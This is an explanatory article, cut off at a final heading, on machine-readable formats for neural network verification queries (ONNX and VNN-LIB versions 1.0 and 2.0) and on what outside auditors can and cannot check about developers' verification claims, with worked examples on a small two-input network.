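# Machine-Readable Formats for Neural Network Verification Queries, and Whether Outside Auditors Can Check Them

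## What a verification query is and what an auditor has to check

Neural network verification is a branch of formal methods, which uses mathematical proof to establish properties of programs. A verifier is a program that takes a trained network and a statement about its behaviour over a region of inputs, then tries either to prove the statement or to find an input that violates it. For example, the statement might be that no small change to a photograph alters the label a classifier gives it, or that a collision-avoidance controller never advises "clear of conflict" while another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Ordinary testing checks such a statement only at the inputs that testers try.

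*Reluplex* (2017), an early paper, showed that verification is NP-complete for the most common kind of network, so in practice the time it takes can grow exponentially with the network's size. Since 2020, research groups have entered their verifiers in a yearly competition, VNN-COMP. Its latest report, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), describes the two standard formats that entrants use. The network comes in an ONNX file (Open Neural Network Exchange, a common format for trained networks), and the statement to check comes in VNN-LIB, a small logical language designed for this purpose.

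Researchers adopted these formats to compare tools. A developer might also give the same files to an auditor, who could check the developer's claim by running a verifier of the auditor's choice. Here, an auditor is any party outside the developer that does not want to take the developer's word. How much the auditor learns depends on what the files contain and what the verifier's answer means.

### A network as a function

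A feed-forward network passes numbers through a sequence of layers in one direction. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(s) = max(0, s), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A ReLU is "on" when it passes its input through and "off" when it outputs zero. The weights no longer change after training, so the network is a mathematical function. *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet* (Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2023) represents this function as a chain of operators, each applied to the output of the one before.

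Here is a network small enough to work through by hand, with two inputs, x1 and x2, that each lie between 0 and 1:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- y = h1 + h2

At the input (1, 0.5) both ReLUs output 0.5, and y is 1. Suppose the developer claims that y stays below 1.25 for every input.

### From a claim to a search

That claim covers infinitely many inputs. Verifiers deal with it by turning it around and looking for a single violation:

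0 ≤ x1 ≤ 1, and 0 ≤ x2 ≤ 1, and y ≥ 1.25

This description of a violation is the query. If some input satisfies all of it, the query is satisfiable, or "sat", and that input is a counterexample to the claim. If no input does, the query is unsatisfiable, or "unsat", and the claim holds. These terms come from logic solvers and seem backwards at first, since the developer hopes for "unsat". A verifier can also return "unknown" because its method is too imprecise to settle the query or it runs out of time.

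A common claim of this kind is local robustness, which concerns a single input, such as a photograph, and a distance ε. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines it as every input within ε of the original getting the same label as the original. Distance is often measured as the largest change to any single coordinate, so each pixel may change by at most ε. A classifier's label is the class with the highest score, so the query is whether there is an input within ε at which some other class scores higher than the original one. With ten classes, the claim can be violated in nine ways, which the query joins with "or".

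### Interval bounds and case splits

The method that takes the least computation on the example query is bound propagation, which carries lower and upper limits forward from the inputs, layer by layer. In its simplest form, interval bounds, the verifier keeps only a lower and an upper limit for each neuron. It calculates the upper limit of a weighted sum by using the upper limit of each input with a positive weight and the lower limit of each input with a negative weight. So x1 + x2 − 1 is at most 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and x1 − x2 is at most 1 − 0 = 1. Neither can fall below −1. After the ReLUs, h1 and h2 each lie between 0 and 1, which puts y between 0 and 2. That range includes values above and below 1.25, so the verdict is "unknown".

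The limit of 2 is correct but too loose to help, because the calculation let x2 be 0 and 1 at once. h1 reaches 1 only when x2 is 1, and h2 reaches 1 only when x2 is 0. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) ranks interval propagation as the fastest and loosest of the main bound-propagation methods. Interval propagation keeps only the endpoints of each quantity's range and discards the relations between quantities, including the one between a ReLU's input and its output.

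An exact answer takes more work. *Learning to Split* (Swisa and Katz, 2025) uses a two-ReLU network much like this one to show why case splitting works. Fixing every ReLU as on or off leaves a linear problem that is easy to solve, and two ReLUs give four such cases.

| h1 | h2 | Where this case applies | y in this case | Largest y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | x1 + x2 ≤ 1 and x1 ≤ x2 | 0 | 0 |
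| off | on | x1 + x2 ≤ 1 and x1 ≥ x2 | x1 − x2 | 1, at (1, 0) |
| on | off | x1 + x2 ≥ 1 and x1 ≤ x2 | x1 + x2 − 1 | 1, at (1, 1) |
| on | on | x1 + x2 ≥ 1 and x1 ≥ x2 | 2·x1 − 1 | 1, wherever x1 = 1 |

The true maximum is 1. The query is unsat, and the claim holds with 0.25 to spare.

Verifiers usually combine the two methods in branch and bound, which computes bounds and splits only where the bounds don't settle the question. In the example, a verifier that begins by splitting on h1 finds that when h1 is off, y equals h2, which interval bounds show is at most 1. It doesn't need to split that half again, so it checks three cases instead of four. A verifier could also split the input region instead of the ReLUs. In a horizontal strip where x2 runs from a to b, h1 is at most b and h2 is at most 1 − a, so y is at most 1 + (b − a). Five strips of width 0.2 lower the limit to 1.2 in every strip,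 which proves the claim with interval bounds alone. Four strips are not enough, because they give a limit of exactly 1.25.

The problem is hard because a network with N ReLUs can have up to 2^N on/off patterns. Demarchi and colleagues illustrate VNN-LIB with a cruise-control network of 30 ReLUs, which is tiny by modern standards and still allows about a billion patterns. A good verifier skips nearly all of them, but this can't be guaranteed in advance.

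Two terms describe how far a verifier's answers reach. A verifier is sound if it never reports a false claim as proved. It is complete, in the definition of Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, if it always arrives at a proof or a counterexample in finite time. Interval bounds on their own are sound and incomplete, as the example shows, and suitable splitting makes them complete. Soundness is the one an auditor cannot do without. An incomplete verifier wastes the auditor's time, whereas an unsound one can put its stamp on a false claim. (Soundness alone is cheap, admittedly: a program that answered "unknown" to everything would have it.)

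### What the auditor receives

A developer can give an auditor the model file (the network's structure and weights), the query file, and the verdict. A "sat" verdict can come with a counterexample, and an "unsat" verdict may come with a certificate, which is a record of why no violating input exists, in a form that a small separate program can check.

Research papers often treat the network as part of the query. *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (2022), for instance, defines a query as a triple of network, input property and output property. A VNN-LIB file leaves out the network, which is stored in a separate file. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines the meaning of a VNN-LIB file as a function that takes one or more models and returns true or false, so the file by itself is neither sat nor unsat. A verdict therefore applies to a query and a model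 together, and an auditor needs both files to check it.

A query file specifies input limits that a sentence in a safety report can leave ambiguous. For example, "the output remains below 1.25 for all normalised inputs" does not give the input range. Some engineers normalise to the range from 0 to 1, others to the range from −1 to 1. On the wider range the claim is false, because the network outputs 2 at (1, −1). A machine-readable query contains the limits as numbers in a fixed grammar, and the verifier uses exactly those numbers. The auditor can also give the same file to a second verifier and see whether the verdicts agree.

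A typed query also declares the number type of each input and output, such as 32-bit floating point, and the shape of its array. A type checker can then reject a query that refers to the third input of a two-input network before anyone runs a verifier on it. The types also record which arithmetic the query's author intended. The first version of VNN-LIB had no way to record this, which Roy and colleagues count among its main faults.

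The two verdicts are not equally easy to check. Suppose the developer had claimed that y never reaches 0.9. A verifier would return "sat" with a counterexample such as (1, 0.5). The auditor runs the network once on that input and gets y = 1, which disproves the claim even if the verifier has bugs.

An "unsat" verdict comes with no input for the auditor to test. The auditor could run the example network on a fine grid and never see y exceed 1, but the points between the grid lines would remain unchecked. Testing every input is impractical even for this network. There are about a billion 32-bit floating-point numbers between 0 and 1, so there are about 10^18 pairs, which would take some 36 years to test at a billion runs a second. As Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) explain in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, a satisfying input is its own proof, but someone has to produce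 a certificate for an unsat verdict. For the example network, the table of four cases could serve as that certificate, since a sceptic can check each row without trusting whoever wrote it.

The competition's rules reflect the same imbalance. When two tools disagree and nobody knows the true answer, the organisers put the burden of proof on the tool that reports a violation, because they can test a violation. Ladner and colleagues describe proofs from tools that report that the property holds as a longer-term goal.

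### Five questions

An auditor who has these files has to check five things, and a claim can pass four of them and fail the other.

1. Does the query match the claim?
2. Is the model file the deployed model?
3. Is the arithmetic in the proof the arithmetic of the running model?
4. Is the verdict right?
5. Can the auditor get the files and afford the check?

A small mistake can make a query fail to match the claim it is meant to check. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that VNN-LIB supports only searches for a satisfying input, so whoever writes the query must negate the claim by hand. In the example, someone who forgets to do this and writes y < 1.25 gets "sat" at (0, 0), and learns nothing about whether the claim always holds. The choice between strict and non-strict inequalities also matters. The claim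 "y never reaches 1" is false, and the query y ≥ 1 returns the counterexample (1, 0). But the query y > 1 is unsat, and a careless author could present that result as a proof of the claim.

Published work contains mistakes of this kind. Demarchi and colleagues give a formula for their cruise controller that limits the suggested acceleration to between −3 and 1, but their explanation of the formula gives the range as −1 to 3. An acceleration of 2 fits the explanation but violates the formula. A type checker would accept both versions, since both are well-formed statements about one number. The word "robustness" can cause the same problem. Szász and colleagues take it to mean that the label stays the same, while Cordeiro and colleagues define it as a limit on how far the output values move. When two classes score almost equally, a network can satisfy the second definition and fail the first.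 Only a person who knows what the requirement was for can tell which query is right.

An auditor has to trace the model files and their history to check that the verified model is the deployed one. Developers usually train a network in one software framework and then convert it to ONNX, so the proof concerns the converted copy, as Cordeiro and colleagues stress. Roy and colleagues describe how users of the older VNN-LIB merged models into a single file to state properties that involve several networks, so the file they verified was not one they deployed. A checksum can show that two files are identical, but not that the product in the field loads either of them.

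Even the right file does not settle how the arithmetic is done. Many verifiers reason about networks over the real numbers, while a deployed network almost always runs in floating point, where results depend on rounding and on the order of operations. The example claim holds by a margin of 0.25, far more than the rounding error from two neurons, but rounding could matter for larger networks or tighter claims. To find the worst case, Szász and colleagues built networks that detect features of the machine they run on, such as the precision and order of its additions, and change their behaviour accordingly. Every verifier they tested missed the hidden behaviour. They argue that more careful arithmetic inside the verifier would not have helped, because the verifier would still be proving a theorem about the idealised network.

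Whether the verdict is right is a separate question that depends on the verifier itself. Isac and colleagues worry that verifiers are complicated programs that may contain bugs, and that they use floating-point arithmetic to run fast. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) gives numerical instability as one reason a verifier might wrongly return "unsat". Running a second verifier helps, although two tools that use the same method or library can share a mistake. A certificate is a stronger remedy, provided that the program that checks it is simpler than the one that produced it.

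Finally, an auditor needs access to the model and the resources to run the verifier, and lacking either can prevent the earlier checks. Developers may regard the weights as a trade secret, and an auditor cannot rerun a query without the model file. Rerunning queries also takes time, machines and sometimes software licences. VNN-COMP caps the combined time limits of each benchmark, a set of related queries, at six hours, so a benchmark of 100 queries allows an average of 3.6 minutes each. A query that exceeds its limit returns "unknown", which neither supports nor refutes the claim. Several verifiers in the 2026 competition also depend on commercial software such as MATLAB or the Gurobi optimiser.

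## The VNN-LIB query language, versions 1.0 and 2.0

VNN-LIB is based on SMT-LIB, the standard input language of SMT solvers, which are programs that decide whether a formula about numbers, arrays or bits has a solution. The VNN-COMP website cites SMT-LIB as a standard format that helped its field advance, and lists progress on VNN-LIB as one of the competition's goals. Entrants have had to read VNN-LIB since the second competition, in 2021. Demarchi and colleagues described the design in 2023, with ONNX for the network and SMT-LIB's notation for the property.

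Cordeiro and colleagues place version 1.0 inside a small fragment of SMT-LIB, quantifier-free linear real arithmetic. A formula in this fragment compares sums of variables multiplied by constants, and joins the comparisons with "and" and "or". It cannot contain "for all". Take the two-input example network again, with the claim that y stays below 1.25. In version 1.0, where a query is a bare list of assertions, it looks like this:

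```
(assert (>= X_0 0.0))
(assert (<= X_0 1.0))
(assert (>= X_1 0.0))
(assert (<= X_1 1.0))
(assert (>= Y_0 1.25))
```

The operator comes before its arguments, so the last line means y ≥ 1.25. Names beginning with X stand for elements of the network's input, and names beginning with Y stand for elements of its output.

### Four faults in version 1.0

Roy and colleagues find that this version is not expressive enough and has no formal syntax, no types, and no semantics, meaning no rule that turns a file into one exact mathematical problem.

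The lack of a syntax has led to different rules for naming variables. Demarchi and colleagues require the names in a query to match those in the ONNX file, whereas Roy and colleagues describe a fixed convention of X for inputs and Y for outputs. For multidimensional arrays, Demarchi and colleagues allow two notations, one with an index per dimension and an "unrolled" one with a single running number. They call the running number row-major, meaning that the last index changes fastest, but their printed formula makes the first index change fastest. In an array of two rows and three columns, counting from zero, number 2 is the element in row 0, column 2 in row-major order, but the element in row 0, column 1 by the formula. If one programmer followed the words and another the formula, their tools would apply the same limit to different pixels, and neither tool would report an error.

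In practice, the competition's example parser served as the definition of the language. The documentation of *vnnlib*, an early Python parser, describes its input as a superset of what the example parser accepted. Roy and colleagues report that verifiers ended up with mutually incompatible variants of the language.

The lack of a semantics could reverse a verdict. Demarchi and colleagues describe the output constraints in a query as the safe zone, where the network's output should lie, but the competition's rules treat the whole file as the description of a violation. A file that limits y to values below 1.25 therefore expresses the developer's claim under the first reading and its opposite under the second, and version 1.0 does not settle which is correct. Nobody can prove a verifier correct for a language without a defined semantics, and Roy and colleagues add that this also holds back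 work on certificates.

Version 1.0 has no types, so an auditor cannot tell from the five lines above whether X_0 is a real number or a 32-bit floating-point number.

### Networks altered to fit the language

Version 1.0 assumes one network with one input array and one output array. In the competition, a query sets conditions on the inputs and, separately, conditions on the outputs. When a requirement didn't have this form, the benchmark's proposers changed the network to make it fit. Ladner and colleagues reproduce the proposers' explanations.

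LinearizeNN concerns a network that steers a taxiing aircraft. Its inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers that control the appearance of a generated camera image. The proposers had approximated the controller with a set of linear models and wanted to check that the network's output always stays within a stated margin of the linear one. Because this condition compares an output with a formula in the inputs, they added a skip connection, which copies the inputs to the end of the network, and a layer that calculates the formula there. For the small example network, one could similarly check that y never exceeds x1 by adding an output z = y − x1 and asking whether z can be positive. Version 1.0 can express the condition on z because it refers only to outputs, but the ONNX file now has an output that the deployed network lacks.

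The ml4acopf benchmark comes from power engineering. A network predicts settings for an electricity grid, and these settings must not violate the grid's physical limits by more than a tolerance. Calculating the violation requires sines and cosines, which VNN-LIB does not have, so the proposers built the calculation into the network as a second component after the predictor.

NN4Sys includes a "learned index", which replaces the lookup structure of a database. The original index is a tree of networks, in which one network's output selects the network in the next stage that answers the request. Its proposers found this selection step inconvenient or impossible to verify, so they trained a single larger network to replace the tree.

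None of the three verified files is the deployed one. In LinearizeNN and ml4acopf, the altered file contains the original network, so an auditor with both files could compare the weights and check the added layers by hand. In NN4Sys, the larger network was trained separately and has its own weights, so an auditor has nothing to compare, and a proof about the larger network is not evidence about the tree.

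Changes like these also have causes other than the query language. One benchmark uses vision transformers with fewer layers and a different kind of normalisation because the originals were too hard to verify, a problem that a better query language would not have solved.

### A version 2.0 query

Matthew Daggitt of the University of Western Australia asked for comments on a draft of version 2.0 on the *vnn list* mailing list in July 2025. He announced the finished standard that December (Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, describes its features), and Roy and colleagues published its theory the following May. A version 2.0 file opens with a line that gives the version of the language. The query for the example network then continues:

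```
(declare-network small
  (declare-input X float32 [2])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1]))

(assert (>= X[0] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (>= X[1] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[1] 1.0))
(assert (>= Y[0] 1.25))
```

The assertions have barely changed, but the declaration is new. It gives each input and output a name, a number type and a shape. The shape [2] means a list of two numbers, and an input with shape [1,3,224,224] would be a single image with three colour channels of 224 by 224 pixels. Indices start at zero, and a reference must give one index for every dimension.

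The types support three checks. In the first, the type checker checks the query alone, testing whether each index is in range and whether each constant belongs to the type it is compared with, so 0.5 would pass next to a float32 variable and fail next to an int32 one. The second tests whether the model's inputs and outputs have the declared types and shapes. The third tests whether a counterexample supplies an array of the right type and shape for every declared input.

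In version 2.0, a comparison or calculation cannot mix values of different types. The language does not convert types automatically, even between ONNX types where conversion would be safe, such as from a 16-bit to a 32-bit float. This is sometimes tedious for the query's author, but it means an auditor has no hidden conversions to find.

A network can have several inputs and outputs. Roy and colleagues give the example of a detector that takes an image and ten numbers of metadata, and returns an object's position and a list of class scores. The verifier matches the declared inputs to those in the ONNX file by order, because names in the two files need not agree. A developer can therefore export a model again with new internal names without rewriting the queries. Matching by order also allows a mistake that no type checker can catch. If a network takes a temperature and a pressure, each a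 single float32, and the query's author declares them in the wrong order, the query is well typed but limits the wrong quantities.

Queries can also refer to hidden nodes, the intermediate results inside a network. The line `(declare-hidden Z float32 [1,128] "hidden")` gives the name Z to an array of 128 numbers that a layer produces. The text in quotation marks is the name of that result in the ONNX file, so the query can stop working if an export tool renames that result.

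Version 2.0 does little to shorten queries, because its grammar still compares single numbers. Cordeiro and colleagues mention a version 1.0 robustness query for a small image classifier that runs to a couple of thousand lines because it has to limit every pixel separately. One competition benchmark allows changes to all 150,528 input values of an image network, which takes more than 300,000 comparisons to write down. An auditor can't check a file like that by eye, but could check it with a short script that regenerates the limits from the original image and ε.

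### Several networks in one query

Some claims compare two runs of the same network. An engineer might require, for instance, that the output y of the example network never falls when x1 rises and x2 stays the same. Version 2.0 can express this by declaring the network twice:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input A float32 [2])
  (declare-output B float32 [1]))

(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
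  (declare-input C float32 [2])
  (declare-output D float32 [1]))

(assert (<= A[0] C[0]))
(assert (== A[1] C[1]))
(assert (> B[0] D[0]))
```

A violation would be a pair of inputs in which the second has the larger x1 and the smaller output. None exists, because raising x1 never lowers either ReLU, so the query is unsat. The phrase `equal-to` requires the two declarations to use the same model file, so two different files that compute the same function don't satisfy it.

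The related phrase `isomorphic-to` applies to networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining. Their shapes must match, but their number types may differ. Both phrases can save the verifier time, since bounds computed for one network may carry over to the other. Version 1.0 users lost this advantage because they had to merge the networks into one file.

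These features make at least some of the modifications in the three benchmarks unnecessary. The condition in LinearizeNN becomes an ordinary assertion, because a 2.0 assertion can compare an output with a sum of multiplied inputs. The gain is smaller for ml4acopf, because the grammar has addition, subtraction and multiplication but no sine or cosine, so a network still has to calculate the violation. But the benchmark's proposers could put that calculation in a second ONNX file and use `==` assertions to set its inputs equal to the predictor's outputs, without changing the predictor's file. The learned index could use one declaration per network and express the switch as an "or" over the possible routes, though this would quickly become unwieldy for a large tree.

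All three benchmarks had a 2.0 version in the 2026 competition, but the report still describes the alterations to them. Rewriting a query in the new syntax does not restore the original network.

### What a query means

The semantics of version 2.0 is an existence statement. For a query with network declarations N and assertions A, and a set of models M, it is:

∃X such that every assertion a in A is true in Δ(N, M, X)

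Here X assigns an array to each declared input. The environment Δ is a table that gives every variable in the query a value. Inputs take their values from X, while hidden nodes and outputs take the values the model calculates from X. With X = (1, 0.5), the table for the first query contains X[0] = 1, X[1] = 0.5 and Y[0] = 1. This X meets the four input limits, but the assertion Y[0] ≥ 1.25 is false, so X does not satisfy the query.

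The number type determines which arrays count as candidates for X. With float32, the candidates are pairs of 32-bit floating-point numbers, and "unsat" means that no such pair violates the claim. The definition also settles the old ambiguity over safe zones, because a file now always describes the inputs being searched for. The query writer still has to negate the claim by hand.

Filling in the table in this definition is hard because it depends on what the model calculates, and ONNX has no formal semantics and changes with each release. Roy and colleagues address both problems with a "network theory", a list of everything a model format must provide before a VNN-LIB query has a meaning. The list includes the available number types and the set of values each one stands for, the rules for comparing and adding those values, a way to refer to the results of individual nodes, and a function that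 gives the mathematical meaning of any model.

The definition of VNN-LIB refers only to this list. Each version of ONNX's operator set (opset) would have its own network theory, so if a future opset adds a floating-point type, its theory changes but the language does not. The same approach would work for other model formats, such as PyTorch's.

A query file doesn't name an opset. The verifier reads the opset number from the model file, and it should stop with an error if a query comes with several models that use different opsets. Roy and colleagues point out that anyone who reports a verdict should record both the VNN-LIB version and the ONNX version, and that people sometimes don't.

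The network theory shows an auditor what the standard defines and what it assumes, but it does not define what is assumed. Until someone writes down the function that gives an ONNX model its meaning, even a precise float32 query refers to a network that is not precisely defined. In 2024 a working group began writing a semantics for a part of ONNX meant for safety-related systems, and by 2026 it had not announced a release date.

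### The type "real"

Roy and colleagues could have ruled that verifiers which reason over the real numbers don't comply with the standard. They decided to let the author of a query permit this kind of reasoning, by using a special number type called `real`:

```
(declare-network small
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
```

This declaration lets the verifier read the ONNX file as a function on real numbers, whatever types the file contains. Only the shapes have to match. A query that uses `real` has to use it everywhere, so an author can't reason exactly about one part of a query and loosely about another. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that a verdict on such a query may be wrong for the model as it runs.

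The choice makes no difference to the claim that y stays below 1.25, but it would matter for the claim that y never exceeds 1. That claim holds over the reals with no margin, so a proof in real arithmetic doesn't rule out rounding pushing an output slightly above 1. Conversely, a verifier may report a counterexample that violates a `real` query by a tiny amount. The report is correct under the query's semantics, but an auditor who runs the deployed model on that input may see no violation.

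The reasons for the compromise are mostly practical. Few people would use a standard that excluded most verifiers, and writing `real` at least puts the assumption in the file, where an auditor can search for it. Switching to the stricter question then requires changing one word in each declaration.

The weakness is that the query's author decides whether the verifier may calculate with real numbers, and that author is often the developer whose claim the auditor is checking. Developers have good reason to choose `real`, since more tools accept it. The standard also sets no error bound for a `real` verdict, so the auditor has to find one by other means. A verifier may also fail to honour a float32 declaration, and a tool that calculates with real numbers anyway returns the same "unsat" as one that accounts for rounding.

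Comparing a network with its quantised version, which stores its numbers as low-precision integers, is especially awkward. An auditor might want to confirm that the 8-bit network gives nearly the same scores as the float32 original. `isomorphic-to` allows the two to have different types, but the ban on mixing types rules out an assertion that subtracts an int8 score from a float32 one. This isn't a problem if the quantised file converts its scores back to float32 before returning them. If it doesn't, the query's author can declare both networks as `real`, but this leaves the verifier to determine how to treat the rounding inside the quantised network, which the auditor wanted to pin down.

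### One file or two

An SMT-LIB file contains the entire problem, but a VNN-LIB query does not contain the network. If it did, with the weights written as thousands or millions of constants, a verifier would need no other file, and a single checksum would identify the whole problem. The query's meaning would depend only on SMT-LIB, which has a fixed semantics, so the difficulty with ONNX would not arise.

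VNN-LIB keeps the network in a separate file, mainly so that the verifier can work on the same file that the product executes. A self-contained formula with the weights copied into it would make the question clearer, but nobody deploys such a formula. An auditor who received only the formula would therefore have to trust the program that produced it.

Keeping the network and the query in separate files also saves space. The largest image classifier in the 2026 competition with a fixed, well-known design is VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters. At ten characters each, its weights would take up about 1.4 gigabytes of text, and every query about the network would repeat them. Separate files can also be reused in different combinations. ACAS Xu, one of the oldest benchmarks, has 45 small networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid each other. The competition checks four properties on all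 45 networks and six more on one network each, so ten query files produce 186 problems.

The same freedom creates work for the auditor, because a network declaration gives only the number, types and shapes of inputs and outputs. Any of the 45 ACAS Xu networks fits the same query, and so would a harmless network with five inputs and five outputs trained as a substitute. The query file contains neither the model's file name nor its checksum, so only the command that starts the verifier links the query to a particular model. An auditor who wants to know later what was proved has to keep that command, both files and their checksums, but the query language does not require a developer to supply them.

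Self-contained queries are useful, especially for networks with integer arithmetic, where bit-vector solvers can take the whole calculation as one formula. For float32 networks of ordinary size, keeping the network and the query in separate files is probably better, because an auditor can easily record two checksums, while a translation of millions of weights is hard to check.

### Parsers, a machine-checked definition, and adoption

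Roy and colleagues wrote out the complete standard in Agda, a programming language and proof checker. Agda rejects definitions that don't fit together, such as a semantic rule that omits a form the syntax allows. Writing the standard this way is good for finding ambiguities that readers of an English text overlook, and it gives other researchers a starting point for proofs about compilers and verifiers. The frozen copy that accompanies the paper, VNNLIB (2026), dates from April 2026. The formalization covers only the query language and takes the network theory as a parameter, so it does not check anything about ONNX.

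Most tools will use a C++ parser to read queries in the standard, and the parser also has Python and Julia versions. The VNN-LIB package for Python reads a query into a type-checked structure and can convert it into the format of earlier competitions, which saves developers much of the work of adapting older verifiers. Daggitt reports that the new parsers run between 2 and 1,000 times faster than those in some existing verifiers. Roy and colleagues describe the C++ parser as compliant with their rules but report no proof that it agrees with the Agda definition.

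A shared parser removes one source of disagreement between tools. Agate, a new entrant in the 2026 competition, still used its own parser, which did not support strict inequalities and so could not read a query such as y > 1. However, a bug in the shared parser would affect every tool that uses it. Keeping at least one independent parser in use would guard against that.

Version 2.0 also standardises the command line, including a `supports` command that lists the features a verifier can handle. A VNN-LIB database collects these lists by installing each registered verifier once and running the command. An auditor can use the database to find tools that accept a particular kind of query, such as queries over two networks.

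Seven months after the release of version 2.0, all 24 benchmarks in the regular track of VNN-COMP 2026 had a 2.0 version alongside the old one. The extended track, for benchmarks that fewer than half of the entrants voted for, had six, four of which existed only in version 2.0. One of these four compares ACAS Xu networks of the same structure, another tests whether an ACAS Xu network's output moves in a consistent direction, a third involves a cruise controller with a non-linear condition, and the last uses a model with several kinds of input. Ladner and colleagues call this wide adoption a positive signal, and the organisers aim to use only version 2.0 next year.

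Much of this was a change of notation. The four new benchmarks contain 50 problems each, or 200 of the competition's 3,618. The other 3,418 also have a version 1.0 file, so they don't need the new features. Ladner and colleagues report that tools could read most of the 2.0 files and fell back on the 1.0 file when they met a construct they didn't support. A tool that fell back answered a query without types. If the 2.0 file declared float32, the tool's "unsat" may answer a looser query than the one in that file, and an auditor relying on the result would have to find out which file the tool read.

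## What an ONNX file computes when it is run

A VNN-LIB 2.0 query has an exact meaning only if the model file has one. An ONNX file fixes a network's structure and weights but leaves open much of how a computer does the arithmetic, so the same file can give different outputs on two machines. The differences are tiny for most networks, but they matter to an auditor because a proof covers only the arithmetic that the verifier assumed.

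### Graph, operators and opset

The ONNX specification defines a computation graph model, a set of data types and a list of built-in operators. *Compiling ONNX Neural Network Models Using MLIR* (2020) describes how a file is laid out. The outermost object, called a "model", combines a graph with metadata. The graph lists its inputs, outputs, nodes and initializers, which are constant arrays such as weights. Each node applies one operator to one or more arrays and passes the result on, and the connections between nodes never form a loop.

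The two-input example network would need four nodes: a matrix multiplication, an addition, a ReLU and a second matrix multiplication. Its initializers would contain eight numbers: four weights for the first multiplication, the constants −1 and 0 for the addition, and two weights of 1 for the second multiplication.

The ONNX file format, the operator set (opset) and each model have separate version numbers. ONNX's *API Reference* lists opset 28 for release 1.23.0, and every major release raises the opset number by one. Verification tools can lag far behind. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) describes a tool that passes specifications to several verifiers. The paper counts 193 ONNX operators, and CAISAR supports a subset of them as defined in opset 13. A developer whose product uses a newer opset may have to convert the model before such a tool can read it, and the auditor then has two files to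 compare.

An ONNX file can load without following the specification. ONNX's security documentation warns that loading a model does not run the format's checker, so an auditor has to run it separately. The documentation also says that ONNX's reference implementation, a program for executing models, is not yet safe for production use on untrusted inputs. An auditor's model file probably counts as untrusted, because it comes from the party under audit.

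### Operators described in prose

The documentation explains most operators in English. In September 2024, Cordeiro and colleagues found that it described convolution, the basic operation of image networks, in a single sentence, as an operator that "consumes an input tensor and a filter, and computes the output". For other details, such as how to add arrays of different shapes, the documentation refers readers to NumPy, PyTorch or TensorFlow, which are separate software projects with their own release schedules.

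A sentence like the one on convolution leaves choices open. A convolution slides a short row of weights, the filter, along the input and calculates a weighted sum at each position. Mathematicians reverse the filter first, but machine-learning software does not. With the input (1, 2, 3) and the filter (1, 0), the output is (2, 3) with the reversal and (1, 2) without it. The sentence doesn't specify which version to use, but this rarely causes trouble in practice because programmers in the field know it from PyTorch and from habit.

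The ONNX Safety-Related Profile working group, which has been writing exact definitions since 2024, now goes by the name SONNX, for "Safe ONNX". Its members include Airbus, Thales and the French research bodies ONERA and CEA, according to *Dependable AI*, an announcement by Critical Software, which also belongs to the group. They want a restricted version of ONNX precise enough for certifying aircraft and other safety-critical systems. In the abstract of *SONNX*, a talk at a 2026 design-automation conference, Jenn wrote that the group intends to stay within the existing standard and promised "initial results".

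Some drafts are public. *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, a paper with a collection of files of the same name, covers a subset of the operators, including addition and the sigmoid function. It describes each one in words, formulas and examples, and from this derives two formal specifications in Why3, a language and tool for proving programs correct. The abstract specification defines the mathematical function. The concrete one is a program that works on C data structures and is proven to compute that function, and Why3 can turn it into C code. A second paper does something similar for whole graphs. Its abstract specification allows the nodes to run in any order that respects the connections, and a proof shows that the concrete version always gives one correct result.

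Critical Software suggests using the resulting code as a trusted reference for testing faster implementations. That would give auditors a fixed standard for comparison, which doesn't exist today. But these are still drafts and cover only part of the operator set.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Even a perfect definition of addition over the real numbers would not determine what a processor returns. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 2^24, which is 16,777,216, but above that only every second one. The sum 2^24 + 1 lies exactly halfway between two representable numbers, and under the usual rule the processor rounds it down to 2^24. So in 32-bit arithmetic

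(2^24 + 1) − 2^24 = 0

while 64-bit arithmetic gives the correct answer, 1. The 64-bit format has the same problem at 2^53. There, (2^53 + 1) + 1 gives 2^53, because the processor rounds each 1 away in turn, whereas 2^53 + (1 + 1) gives 2^53 + 2. Ordinary addition gives the same total however one groups the terms, but floating-point addition doesn't.

Small numbers cause the same effect. In exact arithmetic, the example network outputs 1 whenever x1 is 1. In 32-bit arithmetic with x1 = 1 and x2 = 2^−24 (about 0.00000006), a program that calculates (x1 + x2) − 1 rounds the first sum to 1, so h1 is 0 and y is 1 − 2^−24. A program that calculates x1 + (x2 − 1) makes no rounding error and gets y = 1. The first program therefore violates the claim "y is never below 1 when x1 is 1" and the second satisfies it, although both faithfully implement the same ONNX file.

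An ONNX file does not determine which program runs, because the specification lets a runtime execute the graph by any method, such as interpreting it, translating it into code or using dedicated hardware. A neuron with ten inputs has to add ten products, and there are 34,459,425 ways to add ten numbers two at a time. In floating-point arithmetic, these can give different results because of rounding. The software library, the processor and the batch size can influence which order the machine uses, and on parallel hardware the order may change from one run to the next. Integer addition gives the same result in any order, so quantised networks are easier to handle in this respect.

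### Verdicts that fail on the running network

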